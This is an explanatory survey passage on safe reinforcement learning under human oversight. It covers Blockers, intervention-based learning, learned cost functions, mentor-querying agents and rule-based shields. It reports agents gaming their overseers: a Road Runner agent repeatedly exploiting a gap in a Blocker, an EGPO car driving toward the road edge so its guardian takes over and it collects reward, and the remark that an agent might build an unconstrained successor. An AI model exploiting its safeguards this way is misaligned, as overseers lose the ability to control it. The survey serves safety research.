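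A large enough penalty makes the long detour the best policy for the robot near the stairs, but the Atari results show that training may not keep an agent on its best policy. One possible reason was that the Pong agent chose its actions partly at random. Another was catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving data about it, so its estimate of how bad the zone is can drift.

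To separate the two explanations, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong under a Blocker and counted how often it still attempted the forbidden move. They then removed the randomness, the learning, or both. The table gives attempts per episode.

| How the agent chooses actions | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
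| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing randomness while the agent was still learning increased the attempts, which suggests that randomness was not to blame. Switching off learning reduced them in both rows. The probability the trained agent gave to the forbidden move also kept swinging between one in a billion and 0.3. The test covers one game and one learning algorithm, so other agents may forget less. This agent could relearn the danger only by trying the move again, which is harmless only if something blocks the attempt. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place even after the agent seems to have learned to avoid the move.

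### How reliable a Blocker has to be

The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in every 100,000 frames. At that rate, a similar agent trained for 100 million frames, a common length for Atari experiments at the time, would make about 1,000 attempts. A Blocker that misses one attempt in 1,000 would let through one catastrophe on average, and the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

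Bringing that chance down to 1% requires a Blocker that misses only one attempt in 100,000. Proving that rate is even harder, because a tester would need to see the Blocker stop roughly 300,000 attempted catastrophes without a miss to be 95% confident of it. By comparison, the whole training set for Road Runner had 20,000 frames.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes the Blocker's misses are independent. The Road Runner agent found one gap and returned to it repeatedly. A Blocker with a high average score can fail almost every time once the agent has learned where it is weak.

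Saunders and colleagues concluded that their version would take too much human labour in more complex environments. They suggested several fixes, including agents that learn a model of their environment and supervisors who explain why an action is catastrophic, and later researchers implemented both of these.

### Blockers for agents that plan

An agent with a model of its environment needs less trial and error, so there is less to supervise. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) had an agent learn to predict the next state and reward. The agent planned by simulating random sequences of actions and taking the first step of the best one. After 200 episodes, its successful runs served as the starting point for a model-free agent. A human blocked dangerous actions for at most the first 1,000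 steps, and then a Blocker took over.

On a four-by-four grid with fire squares, this agent caused 7 catastrophes in training, compared with 54 for a purely model-free agent with a Blocker. On an island surrounded by water, which the agent had to recognise from images, it caused 22, compared with 157 for the model-free agent. Planning helped even without a Blocker, when the agent caused 49 catastrophes on the grid and 100 on the island.

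The island experiment also shows why a good test score is weak evidence of safety. After 1,000 steps of human decisions, the planning agent's Blocker caught every dangerous action in a held-out test set. The agent still ended up in the water 22 times, probably because some of what it went on to try didn't resemble the test set.

### Learning from the times nobody intervened

A Blocker learns from a yes-or-no decision about each action. In many real tasks the supervisor gives more information by taking the controls, steering out of trouble and then handing control back. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL) for such cases, and *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021) extended the work. EIL is based on the observation that a supervisor who does nothing is also giving feedback. If the supervisor lets the robot drive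 along the middle lane without intervening, then the middle lane is good enough, even if the supervisor would have chosen a different one.

EIL learns a score $Q(s,a)$, where higher means worse, and the robot always takes the action with the lowest score. The data impose three requirements:

$$\begin{aligned} Q(s,a) &\le B && \text{while the expert lets the robot drive} \\ Q(s,a) &> B && \text{just before the expert takes over} \\ Q(s,a_E) &< Q(s,a') && \text{during the takeover, for every } a' \neq a_E \end{aligned}$$

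Here $B$ is a fixed threshold and $a_E$ is the expert's action. The third line is ordinary imitation. The first two teach the robot to avoid situations where the expert would have to intervene. Spencer and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on $Q$, at least one of the controllers learned during training performs nearly as well, in the states it visits itself, as the best single score function for all the data collected.

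An earlier method, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), adapts DAgger, an algorithm that has the expert label the states the learner visits. HG-DAgger learns only from the human's actions during takeovers. Spencer and colleagues show that a robot trained this way could in theory copy those actions perfectly and still constantly get into situations that require a takeover, because nothing in its training rewards avoiding them.

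One experiment compared the methods on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn in a corridor. Behaviour cloning never learned to avoid hitting the wall, even with 1,680 samples of expert driving. EIL learned to avoid it with 311 samples, about a minute of human control. HG-DAgger, a simpler method, needed only 223 and kept slightly further from obstacles, so it did a little better on safety alone. But it drove poorly. It had learned from emergency swerves, so it swerved too, with a measured jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. In simulation, where the expert was a program, EIL needed the fewest expert samples of any method.

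Because the expert was simulated, Spencer and colleagues could also vary how readily it intervened. An expert that took over at the slightest error slowed learning, because the car never experienced the results of its mistakes, while one that hardly ever took over taught it almost nothing. This is awkward for safety because the most effective expert has to let the car get into some trouble.

### Learning to drive with an instructor

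Researchers have also combined takeovers with full RL. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes EGPO, a method that trained a simulated car under a guardian. The expert was mostly a previously trained driving policy, not a person. The guardian checks each action the learner proposes. If the expert would have chosen that action with a probability of at least $\eta$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the expert drives.

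Peng and colleagues prove a limit on the danger during training. If the expert makes an unsafe move with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the expected discounted number of failures $\hat V$ satisfies

$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'_\eta\Big)$$

where $K'_\eta$ measures how large a set of actions the expert accepts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $K'_\eta = 1$, the right-hand side is $12{,}000\,\epsilon$. The bound then promises less than one failure only if the expert errs less than once in 12,000 steps. In practice EGPO did much better than that, but the proof makes plain that the learner's safety is borrowed from the expert's. When the researchers substituted worse experts, which reached their destination in only 60% or 30% of drives, the learner had more accidents in training.

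A learner under a good guardian also collects the reward for the guardian's driving, so the easiest way for it to do well is to force the guardian to drive. With no countermeasure, the EGPO car learned to head straight for the edge of the road. This earned reward during training because the guardian took over every time. Without the guardian, the car went off the test roads every time and never reached its destination. Peng and colleagues therefore limit the number of takeovers per episode, just as a constrained MDP limits safety violations.

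With the limit in place, the car trained on 100 road layouts and then drove by itself on 50 it had never seen. It reached its destination in 85% of drives, about the same as the expert's 86%, and had fewer than half as many collisions as the expert (0.56 per drive against 1.26). Behaviour cloning was safer, at 0.13 collisions per drive, but reached the destination in only 57% of drives, partly because it drove at about half the speed. In a small trial on a single map, with a human in place of the expert, the car reached 90% success after 15,000 steps and about 6 collisions in training. A standard safe RL method took 185,000 steps and had about 450 collisions before it reached a similar result.

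The next version, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), used a human from the start and removed the reward function. In Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, a person sat at a steering wheel and took over the simulated car whenever it seemed necessary. The algorithm learns to value the human's action above the action it replaced, to explore freely where the human doesn't object, and to avoid takeovers. The penalty for a takeover depends on how far the car's action $a_n$ pointed away from the human's action $a_h$:

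$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top} a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

The takeover penalty is 0 if the human's action and the car's agree in direction and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only at the first moment of each takeover. Basing the penalty on direction proved essential because people react late, and the car may already be correcting itself when they take the wheel. When Li and colleagues applied a flat penalty to every takeover, the car learned to stay parked. With no penalty, it drove toward the edge of the road, as the EGPO car had.

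The table compares HACO with other methods on 50 unseen road layouts.

| Method | Violations in all of training | Success on unseen roads | Violations per unseen drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| RL with a collision penalty (SAC) | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| RL with a cost limit (SAC-Lagrangian) | 1,840 | 73% | 0.72 |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 4% | 2.38 |
| Behaviour cloning | none | 1% | 1.00 |
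| Human driver | – | 98% | 0.16 |

HACO trained for about 50 minutes, and the human drove for a little over a quarter of that time. By contrast, a policy cloned from an hour of ordinary demonstrations almost never reached its destination. But once the human stopped supervising, the HACO car was no safer than the RL car. Even with the human ready to take over, 30 violations occurred during training.

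Most of the ninetyfold drop in training violations came from HACO learning faster. It trained for 30,000 steps, while the RL car trained for a million. HACO had about one violation per 1,000 steps and the RL car about one per 360, so averaged over the whole run, each HACO step was only about three times as safe. The gap was presumably wider in the early steps, when an untrained, unsupervised car is most dangerous.

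In a second simulator, Li and colleagues trained the car in one town and tested it in another. HACO and a standard RL method both reached the destination in 35% of drives, but HACO had 12 violations compared with 81 for the other method, after 8,000 training steps instead of 500,000. Human drivers usually rescued the car by braking, so it also learned to drive too slowly and yield too often at junctions. Two of the researchers later moved from simulators to physical robots. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a method that learns in real time from takeovers, without a reward function or any earlier training.

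### Learning a cost function from labels

Watching every step is exhausting, and some agents act too fast for a person to follow. The evaluator can instead review recordings between rounds of training and label the unsafe ones, and the algorithm can learn a cost function from those labels. RL then continues under that cost function, as it does with constraints learned from demonstrations. This requires no demonstrations, which is useful when the robot's body is very different from a person's.

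In Chirra and colleagues' version, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the evaluator marks a stretch of behaviour as unsafe if any part of it was unsafe. The algorithm has to work out which part. It does this crudely, by giving every state in the stretch the same label and then training a classifier on all of them. With plenty of data, the estimated probability that a state is safe comes out as

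$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)}$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ are how often the state and action occur in stretches marked safe and unsafe. Anything below one half counts as unsafe. Suppose the robot makes 100 runs across the room and falls in 60 of them. The starting square occurs in all 100, so its estimate is 0.4, and the algorithm wrongly classifies it as dangerous. As the robot improves and the safe runs accumulate, the error goes away.

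If every state occurs somewhere in the labelled data, such errors are always on the side of caution, and a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets it under the true cost. The proof does not cover states that never occur in the labelled data.

Some evidence suggests that the learned cost carries over to a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost from a simple point-shaped robot, using only its readings of goals and obstacles, and used it to train a four-legged robot without any new labels. On a task with a boundary, the four-legged robot broke the rule in 0.18% of steps and earned somewhat less reward than one trained with the true cost, which broke the rule in 0.63% of steps. On a task with obstacles, it also stayed within the limit.

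RLSF still requires someone to specify how much total cost is acceptable. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns that too, from one label for each recording. Its model expresses the probability that a whole run is safe as a product of factors between 0 and 1, one for each step. If a run's factors are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2, the model identifies the third step as the unsafe one. Training then keeps the expected sum of the logarithms of these factors above a limit. The resulting policies met the study's safety threshold, an average of no more than 25 violations per run, on all 12 simulated tasks, whereas RLSF exceeded it on one of the driving tasks. That threshold is reasonable if a violation means scraping a kerb, but not if it means hitting a pedestrian.

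People often find it easier to compare two recordings than to judge one. The usual model for learning from these comparisons, Bradley–Terry, bases the probability of preferring one recording on the difference between their scores. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that this model can rank costs correctly but get their sizes wrong. Suppose five runs have true costs of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, and the average may not exceed 10. The true average is 20, so the policy breaks the limit. A model that gives the last run a cost of 30 still ranks all five correctly, but its average is 6, so the policy appears to meet the limit. Safety costs are often skewed this way because one collision leads to others.

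PbCRL also collects a safe-or-unsafe label for each run. It pushes the cost scores of unsafe runs well past the threshold, which stretches out the high-cost end of the scale. The table gives average reward, then average cost, on two tasks with obstacles.

| Method | Goal (cost limit 20) | Button (cost limit 40) |
|---|---|---|
| True cost known | 23.5 / 20.7 | 9.0 / 38.3 |
| PbCRL | 23.4 / 18.5 | 8.7 / 37.5 |
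| Bradley–Terry model | 24.3 / 27.0 | 9.0 / 50.8 |
| RLSF | 5.8 / 8.2 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

The plain Bradley–Terry model broke both limits, as the argument predicts, while RLSF was so cautious that it achieved almost nothing. Chirra and colleagues reported much higher rewards for RLSF on goal tasks, but they labelled every state, which may explain the difference.

These results don't include mistakes by real evaluators. Scripts with access to the true cost supplied the labels for RLSF and for Low and Kumar's method, and PbCRL assumes feedback without errors. This is a serious omission, given that 20 minutes of corrections in Road Runner cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Labelling after the fact also gives up the main advantage of supervision, because the evaluator can mark a collision only after it has happened. These methods therefore need a simulator as much as the demonstration-based ones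 do.

### Judging imagined behaviour

The evaluator can avoid this problem by judging events that never took place. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called ReQueST, which first learns a model of the environment from existing recordings. It then generates imaginary stretches of behaviour, chosen to be as informative as possible, and asks a person to judge them. The answers train a reward model, which helps generate the next batch. The person can watch a robot fall down stairs as many times as needed without a real robot falling. However, each batch takes a great deal of computation, and the person has to wait for it.

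Kazantzidis and colleagues use a human player instead of computed scenarios. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives a car inside the learned model for a few minutes, both well and badly. The software cuts this play into short clips and shows them in pairs. The person says which clip is better and whether either was unsafe, for instance because the car drove onto the grass. This second answer, the justification, is a simple form of the explanation Saunders and colleagues had suggested.

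The justification changes the target for the reward model. An ordinary preference for the first clip might get the label 0.75, and a preference based on safety the label 1. The model predicts the preference from the difference $\Delta$ between the two clips' total rewards:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

With a label of 0.75, the loss is lowest when $\Delta = \ln 3$, about 1.1, so training does not push the clips' predicted rewards further apart than that. No finite $\Delta$ minimizes the loss for a label of 1, so training keeps lowering the unsafe clip's predicted reward relative to the safe clip's. After training, the car plans its route by simulating actions in the learned model and choosing the sequence with the highest predicted reward.

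Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users on a racing game and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. Letting a person generate the clips took much less computation than the alternatives. Preferences produced better driving than other kinds of feedback, and justifications could make it significantly safer. Justifications could also shift the car's priorities, so stressing one danger sometimes reduced performance or made the car less careful about another.

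The procedure depends on the accuracy of the learned model. If none of the original recordings shows a car hitting a pothole, the model's prediction of what happens next may be wrong, and the person may judge a crash that looks harmless. The procedure therefore requires existing recordings of the dangerous situations, or of similar ones.

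## The case for asking an expert only in unfamiliar situations

An agent that works in the world for long will meet situations that no recorded demonstration or human judgement has covered. A junior doctor in that position calls a senior one. She does not need constant supervision or a textbook that covers every patient, as long as she can tell when a case is beyond her. Several research groups want RL agents to work the same way. The agent acts alone in familiar states, and in unfamiliar ones it asks an expert what to do or hands over control. Theorists call this expert a mentor.

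If the agent asks only in unfamiliar situations, the expert's time goes to the states where the agent has most to learn, and requests should become rarer as it learns. The mentor's job is also easier in one respect than that of a supervisor who blocks unsafe actions, because the mentor only has to know one safe way to continue. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that a supervisor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves. For example, an operator at a chemical plant may not see that an odd series of valve settings will burst a pipe, even though they would never choose those settings.

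### Traps

In general, an agent can't learn safely without outside help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions and two possible worlds. In one world, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps choosing it, while action $b$ leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the actions swap roles. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in before its first move, and it can't recover if that move is wrong. Kosoy calls the inescapable state a trap. Most theoretical guarantees for RL assume that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each episode.

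Kosoy's agent can instead delegate a move to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor's policy. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent has not yet discarded. Such an action is safe because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise the advisor moves, and the agent learns from the choice. The advisor must also take the best action with at least a small probability, which lets the agent eventually outperform it.

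Kosoy proves that the number of delegations grows roughly with the fourth root of the agent's planning horizon, so a horizon 16 times as long needs about twice as many. Total regret, measured here against the best possible policy, grows more slowly than the horizon. The proof works only for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, whereas a robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

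### Why a good average is not enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, did without the list of hypotheses and allowed infinitely many states. At each step $t$ of their model, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and either acts or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$ is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ steps is therefore the product

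$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The agent tries to maximise this product but never observes a payoff, because in real life one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Small risks add up over many steps, as they did with the Pong Blocker's misses. An agent that is safe with probability 0.999 at each step performs well on average but has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely.

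In standard learning theory, an agent succeeds if its average regret per step shrinks to zero. That standard is too weak when a mistake can be catastrophic. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. It errs only 0.1% of the time, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ steps minus the agent's. They require both this regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero as $T$ grows.

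### Why no algorithm can do this in general

The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to states it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor takes in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

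A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the assumption with spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer, so the same advice suits both. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good similarity measure must place the two spots far apart. The agent needs accurate distances, but it doesn't need to know $L$ or how the measure works.

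Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. In the worst case, any algorithm whose query rate approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as $T$ grows, although the mentor never would.

To see why, suppose each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions has no risk. With $L=1$, local generalisation lets the other action add a risk of at most 0.00005 in the middle of the section, falling to zero at the edges. The agent can't use the mentor's answer in one section to work out the safe action in another. If it asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and it will guess wrong in about half of them. It will then make around 450,000 wrong moves with an average risk of 0.000025, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is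 about one in 77,000. With more steps, that chance falls further unless the number of questions grows in proportion.

### When asking works

A mentor who decides by flipping 10,000 coins is unrealistic. The positive theorem applies when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. Two measures of simplicity are common for policies that choose between two actions.

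The VC dimension is the largest number of states for which the class contains a matching policy for every possible pattern of actions. For example, a class might consist of all policies of the form "stop within some distance of the stairs, otherwise go on". At any single state, some of these policies stop and others go on. But for two states at different distances, no policy in the class goes on at the nearer one and stops at the farther one, so the VC dimension is 1.

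The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force even the best learner to make, by choosing each state after seeing the learner's previous answers. It is infinite for the staircase policies, because the opponent can always pick a distance between the closest known "go" and the farthest known "stop". The theorem holds for any sequence of states if the Littlestone dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are partly random, so that no small region comes up far more often than its size would suggest.

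Plaut and colleagues' algorithm runs Hedge, a standard method that gives each candidate policy a weight. On randomly chosen steps, it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. It then picks a policy at random according to the weights. The agent takes the action this policy proposes only if the mentor chose that action in an earlier query, at a state within a set distance of the current one. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor what to do.

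Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how much risk each one adds. Suppose a single number describes the state and the agent runs for a million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof allows about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most $0.0001L$. The total added risk is therefore at most about $0.01L$, and the agent queries the mentor on about 10% of steps. Both the total added risk and the share of steps with queries fall as the run gets longer, provided the agent knows the length in advance and sets its distance threshold accordingly.

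### Mistakes with lasting effects

The 2024 model compares the agent and mentor on the same states, and the agent's only aim is to avoid catastrophe, which it could do without getting anything done. The 2025 paper uses an MDP with no resets, where each action affects which states come next and the agent must also earn reward. Plaut and colleagues measure regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. An agent that falls into a trap at the first step loses almost all of the $T$ rewards available, so regret can grow more slowly than $T$ only if the agent nearly always avoids such traps.

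They prove that an agent can achieve this while its query rate approaches zero, under the same conditions as before. The algorithm still avoids catastrophes without observing payoffs, so its guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Some of these functions measure the risk of ending up somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone. An agent that does well on every such payoff function therefore stays close to the mentor's path and earns almost as much as the mentor.

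The guarantee becomes weak when a state takes many numbers to describe, because the agent has to ask about enough states to cover the whole space. In $n$ dimensions, the limit on queries grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over a million steps, again ignoring constants, the limit is about 3% of steps for one dimension, 53% for ten and 93% for a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of queries.

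### Fear of the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter had taken a different approach that needs no measure of distance. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches, say, 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case outcome among those models. An untried action is likely to be disastrous in at least one of them, so the agent sticks to familiar actions and leaves exploration to the mentor. It hands over control when the mentor would get clearly more reward, under a model sampled from the agent's beliefs, than the agent's pessimistic estimate for itself.

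Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help dwindle to zero. They also prove that, for any probability below 1, designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that it has at least that probability of never being the first to cause a given type of event. The designers don't need to be able to define the event, as long as its complexity is within a chosen limit.

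In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieved a similar effect with a simpler agent. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a reward as low as $-L$ is possible, where $L$ is a large number (unrelated to the constant in local generalisation). Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. If it thinks there is a probability $p$ of a change that would pay $-L$ for ever, its predicted value is at most

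$$1-(L+1)\,p$$

A mentor takes over for a step whenever the predicted value is −1 or lower. With $L=999$, a one-in-500 chance of the worst outcome is enough for the mentor to take over.

Novelty raises $p$ because the agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs match everything the agent has observed so far, but pay $-L$ for ever as soon as some new event $E$ happens. Past experience can't refute them, since $E$ has never happened. They carry more weight when $E$ is easy to describe. If $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise $E$, and

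$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, then the agent never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. Every extra bit in the description of the event doubles the $L$ required.

Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, so its average shortfall tends to zero. To learn what the mentors can do, the agent also hands control to them at random, less and less often but for longer and longer. The share of time this takes tends to zero, but slowly. On the schedule in their theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor would still be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step, and about 26% around the billionth. The expected number of handovers for safety has a ceiling however long the agent runs, but the ceiling rises in proportion to $L$, so protection against more complicated events comes with a looser limit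 on interruptions.

No computer can run this agent exactly, because it would have to weigh every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, and say that experiments are needed to determine whether a useful balance of safety and performance exists. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may refuse to achieve something harmless that its mentors could not. Its safety depends on the mentors avoiding catastrophe even when they take over in a situation that another policy created. If the agent builds a successor without the handcuffs, a mentor who takes over the original may be unable to stop the successor.

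### Asking because a state is new, or because it is difficult

Practical systems use rougher signs of unfamiliarity. ThriftyDAgger, an algorithm for robots that learn by imitation, estimates how unfamiliar a state is by training several policies on different random samples of the expert's data and comparing the actions they propose. When the actions are very different, the robot is probably in a state that the expert's data doesn't cover.

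In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue that a robot should not rely on novelty alone to decide when to ask for help. A robot threading a ring onto a peg reaches the same difficult step on every attempt, so the step is familiar, but a small error there ruins the attempt. They therefore also train a model to estimate the probability of completing the task from the current state. The robot asks for help if novelty is too high or the chance of success is too low. It takes back control only when its proposed action is close to the human's and the risk of failure is below a threshold stricter than the one for asking, which prevents a string of brief handovers.

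In the simulated ring task, Hoque and colleagues started every method with 30 human demonstrations. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded.

| Method | Alone | With help available |
|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the novelty test | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without the risk test | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger (the human decides when to step in) | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
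| Behaviour cloning | 24 of 100 | – |

Both tests clearly matter. ThriftyDAgger's lead over HG-DAgger is harder to interpret, because its interventions during training were fewer but longer, giving it about twice as many human actions to learn from. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and all 15 with help, while behaviour cloning never succeeded. In a trial where ten people each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger completed more tasks than the other methods, with fewer interruptions.

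These results show that a robot can often tell when it needs help with a task, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophes. Twenty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, and the only failure tested was not threading a ring. The user also sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of steps, and the algorithm chooses thresholds that only the most novel and riskiest 1% of previously visited states would exceed. If 5% of states are dangerous, the robot will pass through most of them without asking. For safety, the threshold would have to depend on how dangerous a state is rather than on the request budget.

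### Asking too late

All these methods depend on the agent recognising an unfamiliar state before it acts, and the theory assumes it can. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their perfect distance measurements amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. Their proof relies on the distance check to limit the harm from each mistake, so the guarantee can fail if the detector wrongly accepts a single dangerous state as familiar.

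*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this ability in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. An agent trained this way learns to run to the right, and it runs or jumps past the coin when the coin is somewhere else. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal. The researchers let the agent ask for help whenever its preferred action was too uncertain by one of five measures. A second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved, played the expert.

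Asking an expert helped, even when the agent did it rarely. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. It seldom asked when it came across the coin in the middle of the level, although the coin's position was the only thing that had changed. If the coin had been a hazard, the agent would usually have asked too late to avoid it.

Trinh and colleagues then gave the agent a separate anomaly detector, which used either the raw image or the agent's internal representation of it. The detector did better with the internal representation, but only about as well as asking the expert at random moments. Asking at random clearly beat the measures based on uncertainty. They suspect this is because random asking brings in the expert early, while there is still time to reach the coin.

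That advantage disappears if one step is enough to cause the harm. Suppose an agent asks for help at random on 30% of steps. If a mistake takes five steps to develop and help at any of them would prevent it, the agent has an 83% chance of getting help in time. If the mistake takes only one step, such as moving forward at the top of a staircase, the chance is 30%.

To find out why the detectors did so poorly, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, this time with access to the altered levels and the expert. The policy that used the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked more often without the coin in view (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and seemed to use ledges as its cue. The agent's network had probably never learned to represent the coin, since running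 to the right had always been enough.

This evidence comes from one game and one learning algorithm, but a broader benchmark suggests something similar. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent, called the novice, first mastered a set of training tasks alone. It then faced altered tasks, where at each step it could yield control to an expert or take it back, and each step of expert control carried a penalty. The experts were computer programs.

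No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than an anomaly detector in 10. Replacing the methods' timing with that of a policy trained directly on the altered tasks, which would be impossible in practice, substantially improved results in 10 environments. Danesh and colleagues attribute the gap to the methods' reliance on very simple rules, such as asking whenever a single score passes a threshold.

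For those specially trained policies, access to the raw observations also helped in 15 environments, compared with the novice's internal features alone. But a raw image has thousands of dimensions, too many for an agent to cover with questions, so the agent needs a more compact description of what it sees. RL does little to preserve details in that description if they didn't affect reward during training. A robot that learned to navigate on a single floor never needed to recognise stairs, so its network may represent the top of a staircase the same way as ordinary floor.

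## The case for explicit rules, and whether learned rules can be read

If a robot's network represents the top of a staircase as ordinary floor, the robot won't stop there or ask for help. A programmer could instead write the rule "never move onto a stair" and have separate software enforce it on every action. The rule applies from the start of training and needs no human supervisor once it is written.

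Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022) argue in *Don't do it* for using explicit rules rather than human supervision. They accept that having a person block the agent's actions is effective, but object that it is time-consuming and often unrealistic. Their software overrides the agent using symbolic rules, which are statements about objects and the relations between them.

### How a written rule overrides the agent

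The software first describes the scene in a few relations, such as "a car is close" and "a car is directly north". A safety rule links these relations to an action. In Freeway, an Atari game in which the player crosses a busy road, one rule amounts to

$$\text{close}(\text{agent},\text{car}) \wedge \text{north}(\text{agent},\text{car}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{do not move up}$$

The agent proposes an action as usual. If the action would break a rule, the software replaces it with a random action that breaks none. If every available action breaks a rule, the software picks one at random. Nikonova and colleagues tested a version that checks only the agent's random exploratory moves and a stricter one that checks every move.

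Both versions reduced deaths or collisions during training in all five games tested, and they also raised the best scores. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best score rose from 2,780 to 3,820 when the software checked every move. In a simple road-crossing game, the ordinary agent had not learned to cross after 25,000 episodes, while both guided agents learned to do it perfectly. Penalising collisions instead of preventing them gave no improvement. However, Nikonova and colleagues deliberately chose games in which an agent has to stay safe to do well. Rules would not raise the score where the safe choice is slower, as it is for a robot whose fastest route passes the stairs.

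Some deaths still occurred because the rules cover only one step ahead. A player in Freeway can end up between two cars with no safe move left, and ghosts can trap Ms. Pac-Man several moves before they catch her. Human supervisors face the same difficulty when preventing a catastrophe requires an early correction.

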